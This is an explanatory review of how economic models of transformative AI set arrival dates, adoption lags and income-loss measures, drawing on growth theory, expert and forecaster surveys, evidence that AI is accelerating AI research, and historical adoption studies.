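# Timing and income-loss assumptions in economic models of transformative AI: where the numbers come from

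## What the models calculate and where timing and losses enter

Economists call AI transformative when it can do nearly all economically valuable work, or when it changes growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No economy has gone through such a change, so they study it with models, which are short systems of equations for how an economy produces, saves and pays its workers. Modelers must supply numbers for things nobody has observed, including the year the technology arrives, how fast firms adopt it, the cost of a delay and the income people gain or lose. Published results vary widely, and Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, attributes the gap between cautious and dramatic estimates to different assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how fast it spreads and how work is reorganized, not only to different forecasts.

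### Output, tasks and machines

A growth model begins with a production function, Y = F(K, L), which gives output Y for each amount of capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labor L. Output also depends on technology, which economists cannot observe directly. They infer it as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital, with each input weighted by its share of income. The labor share, the fraction of national income that workers receive, is conventionally about 60 percent in the United States. Suppose hours of work grow by 0.5 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and output by 3 percent. The inputs account for 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.9 points of growth, and the remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth.

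The most useful guide to the theory is Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. It starts from two regularities of industrial economies, a roughly constant long-run growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labor share. Whether AI ends both depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits output. With an elasticity of one half, for example, output might be Y = 1/(0.4/K + 0.6/L), where K is machines and L is labor. If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the machines raises it to 1.25, and an unlimited supply of machines raises it only to 1.67, because there is still only one unit of labor. If machines could replace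 workers perfectly, so that Y = 0.4K + 0.6L, output would grow for as long as the stock of machines did. Present estimates put the elasticity between capital and labor at or below one. Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own.

Most of the recent models divide work into tasks, which people or machines perform. The elasticity of substitution across tasks measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Trammell and Korinek describe a version in which machines can do a fraction b of all tasks. When capital is plentiful, machines do every task they can, and workers move into the rest. Each time the remaining fraction halves, twice as much labor goes into each remaining task. Partial automation therefore works like a technology that makes workers more productive, and wages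 at first rise. Once machines can do every task (b = 1), a worker is worth only as much as the machine that could do the same job.

The path of wages on the way to full automation is harder to determine. In an earlier calibration by Korinek and Suh, wages rise, then fall and settle at a low level. Trammell and Korinek point out that a second version of the production function fits the same macroeconomic data equally well but gives a different wage at full automation. This is an identification problem, meaning that the available data cannot be used to distinguish one parameter value from another.

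Coefficient Giving's *catchup growth technical note* gives the growth rate under full automation as s × q − δ, where s is the share of output that the economy invests, q is the yearly output of one unit of machine capital and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. If a dollar of annual output takes two dollars of machines, q is 0.5, and an economy that invests 30 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its machines a year grows at 10 percent. Limited land, energy or materials may lower this rate. Trammell and Korinek let natural resources earn a fixed 5 percent of income and find that steady growth equals total factor productivity (TFP) growth divided by 0.05, so TFP growth of 1 percent a year produces output growth of 20 percent. Wages can rise with output, stagnate or fall toward zero, depending on how closely machines substitute for people and whether a fixed resource limits output,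 while the labor share goes to zero in nearly every case.

Automating research but not production has less certain effects. The review uses an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises technology by about a third of a percent. If better technology funds a proportional increase in automated researchers, each round of improvement is about a third the size of the last, and the gains shrink toward zero unless something else sustains them. The estimates for semiconductors and software are above 1 percent, so in those fields each round would be larger than the last.

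The growth models do not supply a date, so the timing has to come from outside them. Trammell and Korinek attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They also note that ordinary economic statistics cannot rule out a sudden change, because those statistics would give little warning of an acceleration that began inside AI research.

### From output to welfare

Weighing a gain against a risk or a delay also requires a measure of how well off people are. The standard choice is the utility function u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion, which sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1 the formula is replaced by the logarithm of c, so every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 and utility has no upper limit. At γ = 2 utility is −1/c, so raising consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and raising it from 1 to any higher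 level adds less than 1. Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that the result depends almost entirely on γ. With logarithmic utility, the consumption that AI might bring can justify a gamble with a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With a γ of 2 or more, the same kind of model justifies only much smaller risks.

Models also add up welfare over time, using a discount rate to reduce the weight of future welfare. At 3 percent a year, a common value, welfare 23 years ahead counts about half as much as welfare now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the danger of launching a superintelligent system against the deaths from ordinary causes that continue while the world waits. A higher discount rate gives less weight to the centuries of extra life that a successful launch might bring but leaves the risk of dying soon at nearly full weight, so the best launch date moves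 later. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, a higher rate also increases the value lost by postponing that better life, which can move the date earlier.

The models represent uncertain events with a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how to convert a hazard rate for catastrophe into a probability. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, and a cumulative hazard H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H), here about 11 percent. Hazard rates can also represent the arrival of a technology.

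### Five kinds of timing

Words like "timeline" and "delay" cover at least five quantities in this literature. One is the arrival date, when AI reaches its transformative capability in a model. Some modelers fix a year, while others use a probability per period, as in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where households foresee everything except the moment of invention. Others have no arrival date and let capability rise along a curve. The capability threshold also varies. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, require machines that outperform humans at every economically valuable task, a higher threshold than Trammell and Korinek's.

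The adoption lag is the time between a capability existing and its being widely used in production. It is easy to confuse with the capability's arrival because both can have the same effect on output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a scenario model from the Anthropic Institute, multiplies the share of tasks within AI's reach by the share of cases in which people use it. If AI can do 30 percent of tasks and people use it in 40 percent of cases, the result is 12 percent. The result is the same if AI can do 60 percent of tasks and people use it in 20 percent of cases. Output figures alone could not distinguish these two economies, although the second has far more room to grow if its firms catch up.

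A third interval, the takeoff period, runs from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan sets it at 18 months, following the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the group's published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the single figure leaves out the chance of a much longer takeoff.

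Deliberate delay is time that people choose to add to AI development, through a pause or a slower pace. Bostrom and Gan measure it differently. Bostrom counts the years before launch. Gan limits the delay at every level of capability along the way. The leading developer must reach each level no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could overtake it at any of them. A project that fell 14 months behind would break this limit even if it later caught up and finished on time.

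The last timing assumption is the date of a catastrophe, which need not coincide with the arrival of transformative AI. Jones treats the development of transformative AI as a one-off risk, while Growiec and Prettner also allow for disaster long after AI has taken over the main decisions. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises so steeply with capability that three quarters of the risk at full speed falls in the last 3 months of the 18-month takeoff. The calculation excludes any risk after the takeoff ends. Adding or removing a month early in the takeoff therefore changes the total risk much less than adding or removing one near the end.

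Suppose AI automates AI engineering in 2029, surpasses experts in every field in 2031 and comes into wide use in 2041. Three authors who agree on every fact could each date the "AI transition" to a different one of those years.

### Five kinds of loss

A loss is the gap between two paths, so its size depends on the comparison path. This is often the no-AI path, meaning the economy without AI, but for output lost by waiting it is an economy that gets AI sooner. The size of the loss also depends on the period measured. Under one of Gan's policies, a lab spends a year on safety research before it resumes development, and its customers get no service until the takeoff period ends in month 30. They lose all of the service value over the first two years, but only 13 percent of it over five years.

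The labor share measures how an economy divides its income, so it can fall while workers' total earnings rise, fall or stay about the same. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while output ends up 32 percent above the no-AI path. Labor's total income is then 0.45 × 1.32, or 59.4 percent of no-AI output, compared with 60 percent without AI. That is a drop of about 1 percent, even though the labor share falls by a quarter.

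Averages of this kind do not show displacement loss, the fall in earnings of a worker whose job disappears, relative to similar workers who kept theirs. Wages can rise in a model while some people never regain their old pay, but only if the model allows displaced workers to differ from the rest, and many models do not. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, for example, a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group of occupations immediately earns that group's wage.

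Financial models use another quantity, a household's share of total consumption. Households pay for consumption with dividends as well as wages, so a household's loss can't be calculated from its wages alone. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote largely from Chen's outline, models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent and halves the typical investor's share. The investor then consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as before, a loss of 25 percent.

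Permanent catastrophe differs in kind from a loss of income. Growiec and Prettner multiply welfare at each date by the probability that humanity is still alive, so extinction removes all welfare from then on. To compare that with a loss of income, a modeler has to assign a value to being alive, which the utility formula does not supply. With γ above one, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so treating extinction as zero consumption unintentionally makes the loss infinite. Chen acknowledges in the preface that consumption after extinction is better left undefined than set to zero.

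Two papers can both report a 10 percent loss but measure different things. In a hypothetical economy, output would be 100 without AI and 120 with it. One paper models a pause in AI development that reduces output from 120 to 108, and reports a 10 percent loss. The country is still 8 percent richer than it would be without AI, and the gap closes if the pause ends and development catches up. Another paper models no pause, so output reaches 120, but workers receive 54 instead of the 60 they would have received without AI. It also reports a 10 percent loss, but nothing in the model makes this loss temporary. A third paper could just as correctly report a 25 percent loss in the second case, because labor's share of output falls from 60 to 45 percent.

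### Four families of models

Models of automation and growth, such as those in Trammell and Korinek's review, calculate how output, wages and the labor share change as machines take over tasks. They usually leave out catastrophe. Models of welfare under catastrophic risk, such as those by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner, use total discounted utility to calculate how much danger an imaginary planner would accept for faster growth, or how much the planner would spend to reduce the danger.

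Asset-pricing and saving models describe what people do before AI arrives. In Chen's model, investors pay extra for AI stocks because those stocks pay out when AI reduces the investors' consumption. The possibility of extinction lowers this premium because nobody would be left to collect the payout. The stock price in such a model therefore depends on both the chance that AI arrives and the size of the loss, and the price alone is not enough to work out either one.

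In pacing models, the choice is how fast to develop AI. Gan divides a laboratory's computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and calculates the effects of different rules for slowing down. Bostrom asks only when a launch would be best for people now alive, and does not model a laboratory.

| Family | Timing that matters most | Loss at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and growth | Arrival date, adoption lag | Lower labor share, displacement loss |
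| Welfare under catastrophic risk | Arrival date, date of catastrophe | Permanent catastrophe, set against extra consumption |
| Asset pricing and saving | Arrival date, as a probability per period | Smaller share of consumption, sometimes extinction |
| Pacing | Takeoff period, deliberate delay, date of catastrophe | Output or years of life forgone, permanent catastrophe |

### Four grades of evidence

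Nearly all these numbers are calibrated, meaning that modelers choose them from outside data, earlier studies or judgment instead of estimating them within the model. A calibrated value can be anything from a census count to a guess, so it helps to grade each one by whether it was measured, estimated from an analogous past episode, elicited from experts or the public, or assumed.

Korinek and colleagues take the share of American workers in cognitive occupations, 62.4 percent, from measurements in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. For the share of tasks that AI affects today, their model also uses measured data, but only as a proxy, because the data are records of how people use one assistant, Claude.

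The evidence for a parameter's value can differ between scenarios in the same paper. Korinek and colleagues choose values for how many new tasks for people appear for each task that machines take over. Their mildest scenario uses 0.5, which Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated from earlier automation. The other two scenarios assume values of 0.25 and 0. There is a fair case for these assumptions, since AI may create fewer new tasks for people than past machines did, but the historical estimate does not support them.

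Elicited estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. Gan uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, taken from the AI Futures Project, and notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Some of the gap exists because the questions differed. Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates for the separate steps that lead to extinction in their model, so they chose illustrative values themselves.

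Fitted values need the most care because they look like measurements. In Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan solved for this figure using the 75 percent, a second judgment that strict regulation would lower the probability to 40 percent, and an assumption that such regulation works like a 12-month pause at the start. Its apparent precision comes from the algebra, and it can be no more reliable than the weakest of those inputs. Gan says explicitly that nobody has measured what safety research achieves in these units.

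A good grade is also a poor guide to how much a number affects the results. Korinek and colleagues use the same household survey data in all three of their scenarios, but output in 2030 ranges from 1.6 to 32 percent above the no-AI path because they assume different values for AI.

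## When transformative AI arrives: sources of the arrival date

Published arrival dates for transformative AI range from 2027 to 2116. Economists usually take the date from AI researchers, professional forecasters or projections of computing power rather than forecasting it themselves. They then build it into a model in one of three ways.

### A year, a probability or a threshold

The simplest way to model the arrival of transformative AI is to fix a year. This makes the results easy to interpret but removes uncertainty about the date, and people who know that AI will arrive in 2040 plan differently from people who think it might. Using a hazard rate instead keeps that uncertainty in the model.

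The third way starts from computing power. The modeler estimates how much computation AI would need to do a given kind of work, projects how fast the available computation will grow, and finds the year when supply exceeds the requirement. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) cites two growth rates that such a projection could use. Chip performance doubles about every two years, while the computation behind leading AI systems doubled about every six months over the past decade. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the modeler estimated, supply must double about ten more times, which delays the date by about 5 years at the faster rate and 20 years at the slower one.

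Nobody has measured how much computation transformative AI would require. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates it from biological comparisons, while the research institute Epoch AI estimates it from scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves with more computation. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default inputs gave a median arrival date of 2036. These inputs extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the considered view of Epoch's staff.

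The AI Futures Project sets its threshold by extrapolating quantities that can be measured today. Its model first used the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR uses to measure how long a software task AI can complete, in hours of human expert work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon would let a company do without its software engineers. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift were 1.5 today and the milestone required 5, uplift minus one would have to double three times, from 0.5 to 4. The result still depends on a judgment about how much uplift counts as full automation.

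### What happens when only the date moves

Korinek and Suh show how the arrival date affects wages. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can, and they rank tasks by how much computation a machine would need to do them. An automation index rises exponentially, and machines can do every task below it. AGI arrives when the index reaches the most demanding task, but Korinek and Suh place that task exactly where the index will be after T years, so T is an assumption and not a result. They set T to 20 years in a baseline scenario and 5 in an aggressive one. Both numbers come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

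The two scenarios share their other main parameters. At the start, machines do 60.8 percent of tasks and the economy has 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. Machines take over the remaining tasks at an even pace, about 2 percent of all tasks a year in the baseline and 8 percent in the aggressive scenario. Labor stays scarce, and wages stay above the return on capital, until the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks reaches the ratio of capital to labor. With 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, that happens when machines can do 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent, of tasks.

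The aggressive scenario reaches 82 percent in 2.7 years, and wages in the simulation collapse after about 3 years. The baseline takes almost 11 years to reach the same level. Households keep saving in the meantime, and the extra capital raises the share of tasks that machines must take over before labor stops being scarce. Wages therefore rise slightly at first and collapse later, though still before year 20.

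Moving the date changes when wages fall but not how far. With these parameters, the wage starts at about 1.40 units of output and ends at 0.5 in both scenarios, a drop of 64 percent. Long-run growth is also 18 percent a year in both. With the earlier date, workers lose the years of higher pay between the two dates.

Wages can also collapse in this model without AGI. In one variant, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but some always remain for people. Wages collapse almost as they do in the aggressive scenario, then start to recover around year 9, once the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again. In another variant, automation continues at its historical pace, but production also needs a fixed resource such as minerals, with a weight of 10 percent. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Without the fixed resource, output and wages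 grow indefinitely at about 2 percent a year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which retells the main scenarios for a policy audience, therefore stresses the complexity of the remaining work as well as the speed of AI progress.

### The forecasts that modelers borrow

Growiec and Prettner list expected arrival dates from several sources:

- 2027, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025
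- 2032, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026
- 2033, from Epoch's compute model as of 2024
- 2040, from Cotra's model as of 2022
- 2047, from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023

Growiec and Prettner offer the list as evidence that transformative AI is approaching fast. However, the sources did not all forecast the event that Growiec and Prettner define, and at least one entry is not a median. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

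The date of 2047 depends heavily on the survey's wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median answer was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. Answers also shifted depending on whether the researchers gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

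A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), defines AGI more exactly. It polled AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) between April 20 and May 11. AGI counts as having arrived when a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

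The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

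The group's methods are mostly extrapolations. One extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and puts the arrival of the AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Another extrapolates from staff reports of their own productivity and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated paths that match METR's latest findings. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears because several methods rely on the same few months of data from Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the same evidence and puts the chance that the AI researcher arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent.

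| Who or what gave the date | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Epoch's compute model | 2024 version | Transformative AI | 2033 |
| Cotra's compute model | 2022 version | Transformative AI | 2040 |
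| Superforecasters on a panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

Definitions explain some of this spread, but not the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. The AI Futures Project gives an earlier date for surpassing top experts than the panel gives for surpassing a 90th-percentile professional, which is easier. The panel's conditions on cost, commercial availability and general agreement might add a few years to its date, as might the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which its question did not exclude. The panel also answered six months before the AI Futures Project's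 November update. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

Such a date also doesn't match a model of full automation, because the panel's definition leaves out physical work, whereas Korinek and Suh's AGI can do every human task. About 62 percent of American workers are in cognitive occupations, so a modeler who uses the 2050 median for all work assumes, without saying so, that the other 38 percent will be automated by the same date. Some economists define the arrival of transformative AI by economic growth instead. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the odds at about even that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by the end of the century. They define explosive growth as annual world output exceeding 130 percent of its previous maximum. AI could meet every capability definition in the table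 without causing growth that fast.

### From a median year to a yearly probability

A model that uses a hazard rate must convert a median arrival date into a hazard. With a constant hazard h, the probability that transformative AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). At the median this equals one half, so h = 0.693/t. Counting from 2026, a median of 2033 (7 years away) implies a hazard of 9.9 percent a year, and a median of 2050 (24 years away) implies 2.9 percent.

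Suppose arrival brings a fixed benefit, worth 1 on the day it comes, and the discount rate is r. The benefit's present value, averaged over all possible arrival dates, is h/(h + r). At a 3 percent discount rate, that is 0.099/0.129 = 0.77 for the earlier median and 0.029/0.059 = 0.49 for the later one. The same formula applies to a fixed loss.

| Median arrival | Constant hazard per year | Value at 1 percent | Value at 3 percent | Value at 5 percent |
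|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 9.9 percent | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 2040 | 5.0 percent | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2050 | 2.9 percent | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The choice between a hazard and a fixed year has a smaller effect. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit would be worth 0.81 if AI were certain to arrive in 2033, compared with 0.77 under the constant hazard. The constant hazard gives a lower value because it leaves a one-in-four chance that AI arrives after 2040.

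The panel's headline median of 2050 is conditional on AI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80 percent chance, so it needs correcting before it goes into this formula. On the same condition, they gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. A constant hazard of 2.2 percent a year matches these closely, giving 25, 41, 58 and 80 percent. With that hazard, the median moves to the late 2050s, and the benefit is worth 0.42 instead of 0.49.

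At the other extreme, a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 implies a hazard of 38 to 92 percent a year and a value of 0.93 to 0.97. For a fixed benefit, the choice between an arrival date of 2033 and one of 2050 therefore matters more than the choice between 2027 and 2033, though the reverse may be true for anyone who must prepare before AI arrives.

### How earlier forecasts have done

None of these forecasts of full automation has been resolved yet, so the track record covers only nearer milestones, where panels have tended to underestimate progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026, the institute's panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability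 by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But in August 2026, even the fastest version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, and they now believe this is happening.

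The group's forecasts have changed accordingly. At the end of 2025, its model put superintelligence in 2034. The following spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update brought the later milestones forward again. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but an economic model calibrated to any one of these updates could be out of date within months.

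A single median also hides how unsure and divided the forecasters are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A modeler who uses only the spread of experts' medians leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's forecasting errors are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much, because doing well on mathematics and software tests is only part of what the definition requires.

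### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most recent forecasts depend on how much AI accelerates its own development, and the most detailed evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgment that progress is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

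Lifland and colleagues use these figures to estimate a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, or about 2^0.8. The low end of METR's range would give 1.2 and the high end 2.4. The result surprised other specialists too. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The acceleration in the benchmark scores is better established than its cause. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's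 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

Measures of individual productivity give larger numbers and deserve less weight. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good as before, an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If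 Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, discusses a similar report of a fourfold gain. It considers it very unlikely that AI helped as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models. A rising share of AI-led work does not necessarily mean faster progress, because AI may take over tasks that were not slowing the research.

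OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before further training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The earlier rate is a low baseline. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The models still improved a great deal over that period, so a sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss falls does not imply a sevenfold increase in the rate of AI progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount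 of test data.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its research, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that an internal capability index rose at a steady rate and that 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October finding is still evidence that a company can automate most of its coding without a visible change in the pace of research.

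Industry-wide data show that AI progress has accelerated, but they don't establish the cause. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four capability measures show faster progress than a straight line fitted from 2023 onward. The acceleration appears to come from reasoning models, which improve about two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can produce such a jump without AI systems contributing to the research, and the jump might not happen again.

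Suppose a forecaster chose a median of 2050 on the assumption that research would continue at its old speed. If research instead goes twice as fast, the remaining 24 years become 12, so the median moves to 2038, the hazard doubles to 5.8 percent a year, and the fixed benefit from the earlier example is worth 0.66 instead of 0.49. At the ends of METR's range, the median would be 2044 or 2034, and the benefit would be worth 0.56 or 0.74. This calculation makes the generous assumption that one company's progress on well-specified tasks applies to everything the milestone requires, which is especially generous if the milestone includes physical work. It also holds the new speed constant. If each generation of AI makes research faster still, the hazard rises from year to year, and a constant rate with the same median would put too much probability on the first few years and too little on the years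 around the median.

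## How long adoption takes once the technology exists

Firms often take years to adopt a new technology widely because they have to learn what it does well, wait until it costs less than their existing workers or machines, and rearrange work around it. This adoption lag can matter as much as the arrival date. At a 3 percent discount rate, a lag of L years multiplies the present value of a fixed benefit by e^(−0.03L), which is 0.74 for 10 years. With a median arrival date of 2033, a 10-year lag reduces the present value from 0.77 to 0.57 of the undiscounted benefit. A 20-year lag reduces it to 0.42, which is less than the 0.49 for a median arrival date of 2050 and immediate adoption.

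### Corn, motors and computers

The classic measurement of adoption is Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Griliches tracked the share of corn land planted with higher-yielding hybrid seed in each American state and found that it followed an S-shaped curve. In Iowa, the share rose from about 10 to 90 percent in roughly four years in the late 1930s. Farmers in Alabama started about a decade later and switched about half as fast. Profit explained much of the difference. Hybrids had to suit local growing conditions, so seed companies bred them for the most profitable markets first, and farmers switched fastest where the extra yield was worth most.

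American factories were slow to adopt electric motors. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David noted that commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and only about half by 1920. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and owners who simply replaced the engine with a large motor gained little. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-story buildings. These changes paid off mainly in new plants, and adoption was slow partly because the old plants still worked. Manufacturing productivity growth rose sharply in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to motors.

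Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn covered many more cases in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), with 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn measure the time until a technology reaches a country, while David measures the time until it is in wide use. The 45-year average therefore includes the time an invention takes to cross borders but leaves out its slow spread afterward, which makes it a poor estimate of the adoption lag within a leading economy.

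Even after firms adopt a technology, productivity statistics may not show the benefits at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units, and the firm moves 5 of them from production to redesigning its procedures around a new technology. Output falls to 95 units with the same labor. Measured productivity therefore falls by 5 percent, because national accounts mostly ignore the value of the new procedures. When those procedures later raise output, statisticians count the whole increase as productivity, since they never recorded the investment behind it. Measured productivity thus dips and then climbs, like a J. The three economists calculated that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would put American TFP 15.9 percent above the official level at the end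 of 2017.

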